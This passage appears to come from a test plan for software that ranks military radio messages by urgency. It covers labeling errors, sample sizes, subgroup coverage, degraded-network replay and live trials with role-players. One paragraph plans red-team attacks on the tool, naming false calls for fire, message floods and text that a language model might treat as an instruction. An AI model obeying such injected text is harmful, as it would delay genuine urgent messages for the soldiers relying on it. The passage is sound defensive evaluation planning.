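Wrong labels can ruin a test this strict. If officers mislabel three routine messages as urgent, software that correctly ranks them low will appear to have missed three urgent messages. Officers should recheck every apparent miss and a sample of the messages that were labeled routine and ranked low, because rechecking the apparent misses alone can raise the software's score but never lower it.

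The 299 messages also have to be different from one another. Running one message 299 times would show whether a language model gives consistent answers, but nothing about other messages. Messages from the same noisy radio are partly repeats as well. A common approximation multiplies the required number by:

*1 + (m − 1)r*

Here *m* is the number of urgent messages from each session and *r* is the correlation between their errors, from 0 to 1. With 10 messages per session and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and the test needs about 570 messages.

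Software can do well overall and still miss too many messages of one type. If only 30 of the 299 are linked messages, like the patrol's position report, and the software catches all 30, its miss rate for linked messages could be as high as 9.5%. Testing each of five groups to the same standard, such as trained observers on clear radio, trained observers on noisy radio, untrained callers, chat and linked reports, would take 5 × 299 = 1,495 urgent messages.

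At 0.8 messages a minute, collecting 299 urgent messages from ordinary traffic would take about 62 hours of recording if 10% of messages were urgent, and about 26 days if only 1% were. Testers will probably need to write some urgent messages and have soldiers record them over real radios, while keeping the surrounding routine traffic realistic.

### Broken networks, hostile messages and working teams

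Testers should repeat the replay under poor conditions. They would cut words out of transmissions, hold back an hour of reports and release them together, and disconnect the software from the cloud so that it has to use its local model. They should watch the switch to the local model closely, since queued messages could vanish or lose their order. The staff also need to practice working without the software.

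Testing for deception needs a different approach, because the sample-size formula assumes that test messages resemble future ones. An enemy who finds one type of message that fools the software can send it every time, so 299 successes on ordinary messages don't show that the system can resist deception. A separate team should spend several days trying to defeat the system with false calls for fire, false position reports, floods of plausible requests and text that a language model might treat as an instruction. The team should record every method that works and how long each one delays genuine urgent messages.

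Replay is also limited because a recorded caller can't answer questions. The final part of the plan therefore uses live role-players and working fires cells, similar to the randomized trial proposed earlier. Half the teams would start with the tool and half without it, so that practice doesn't favor either arrangement.

Before the first test session, the army should write down which results would stop the tool's release. One sensible condition for release is that no group of callers waits longer with the tool than without it.
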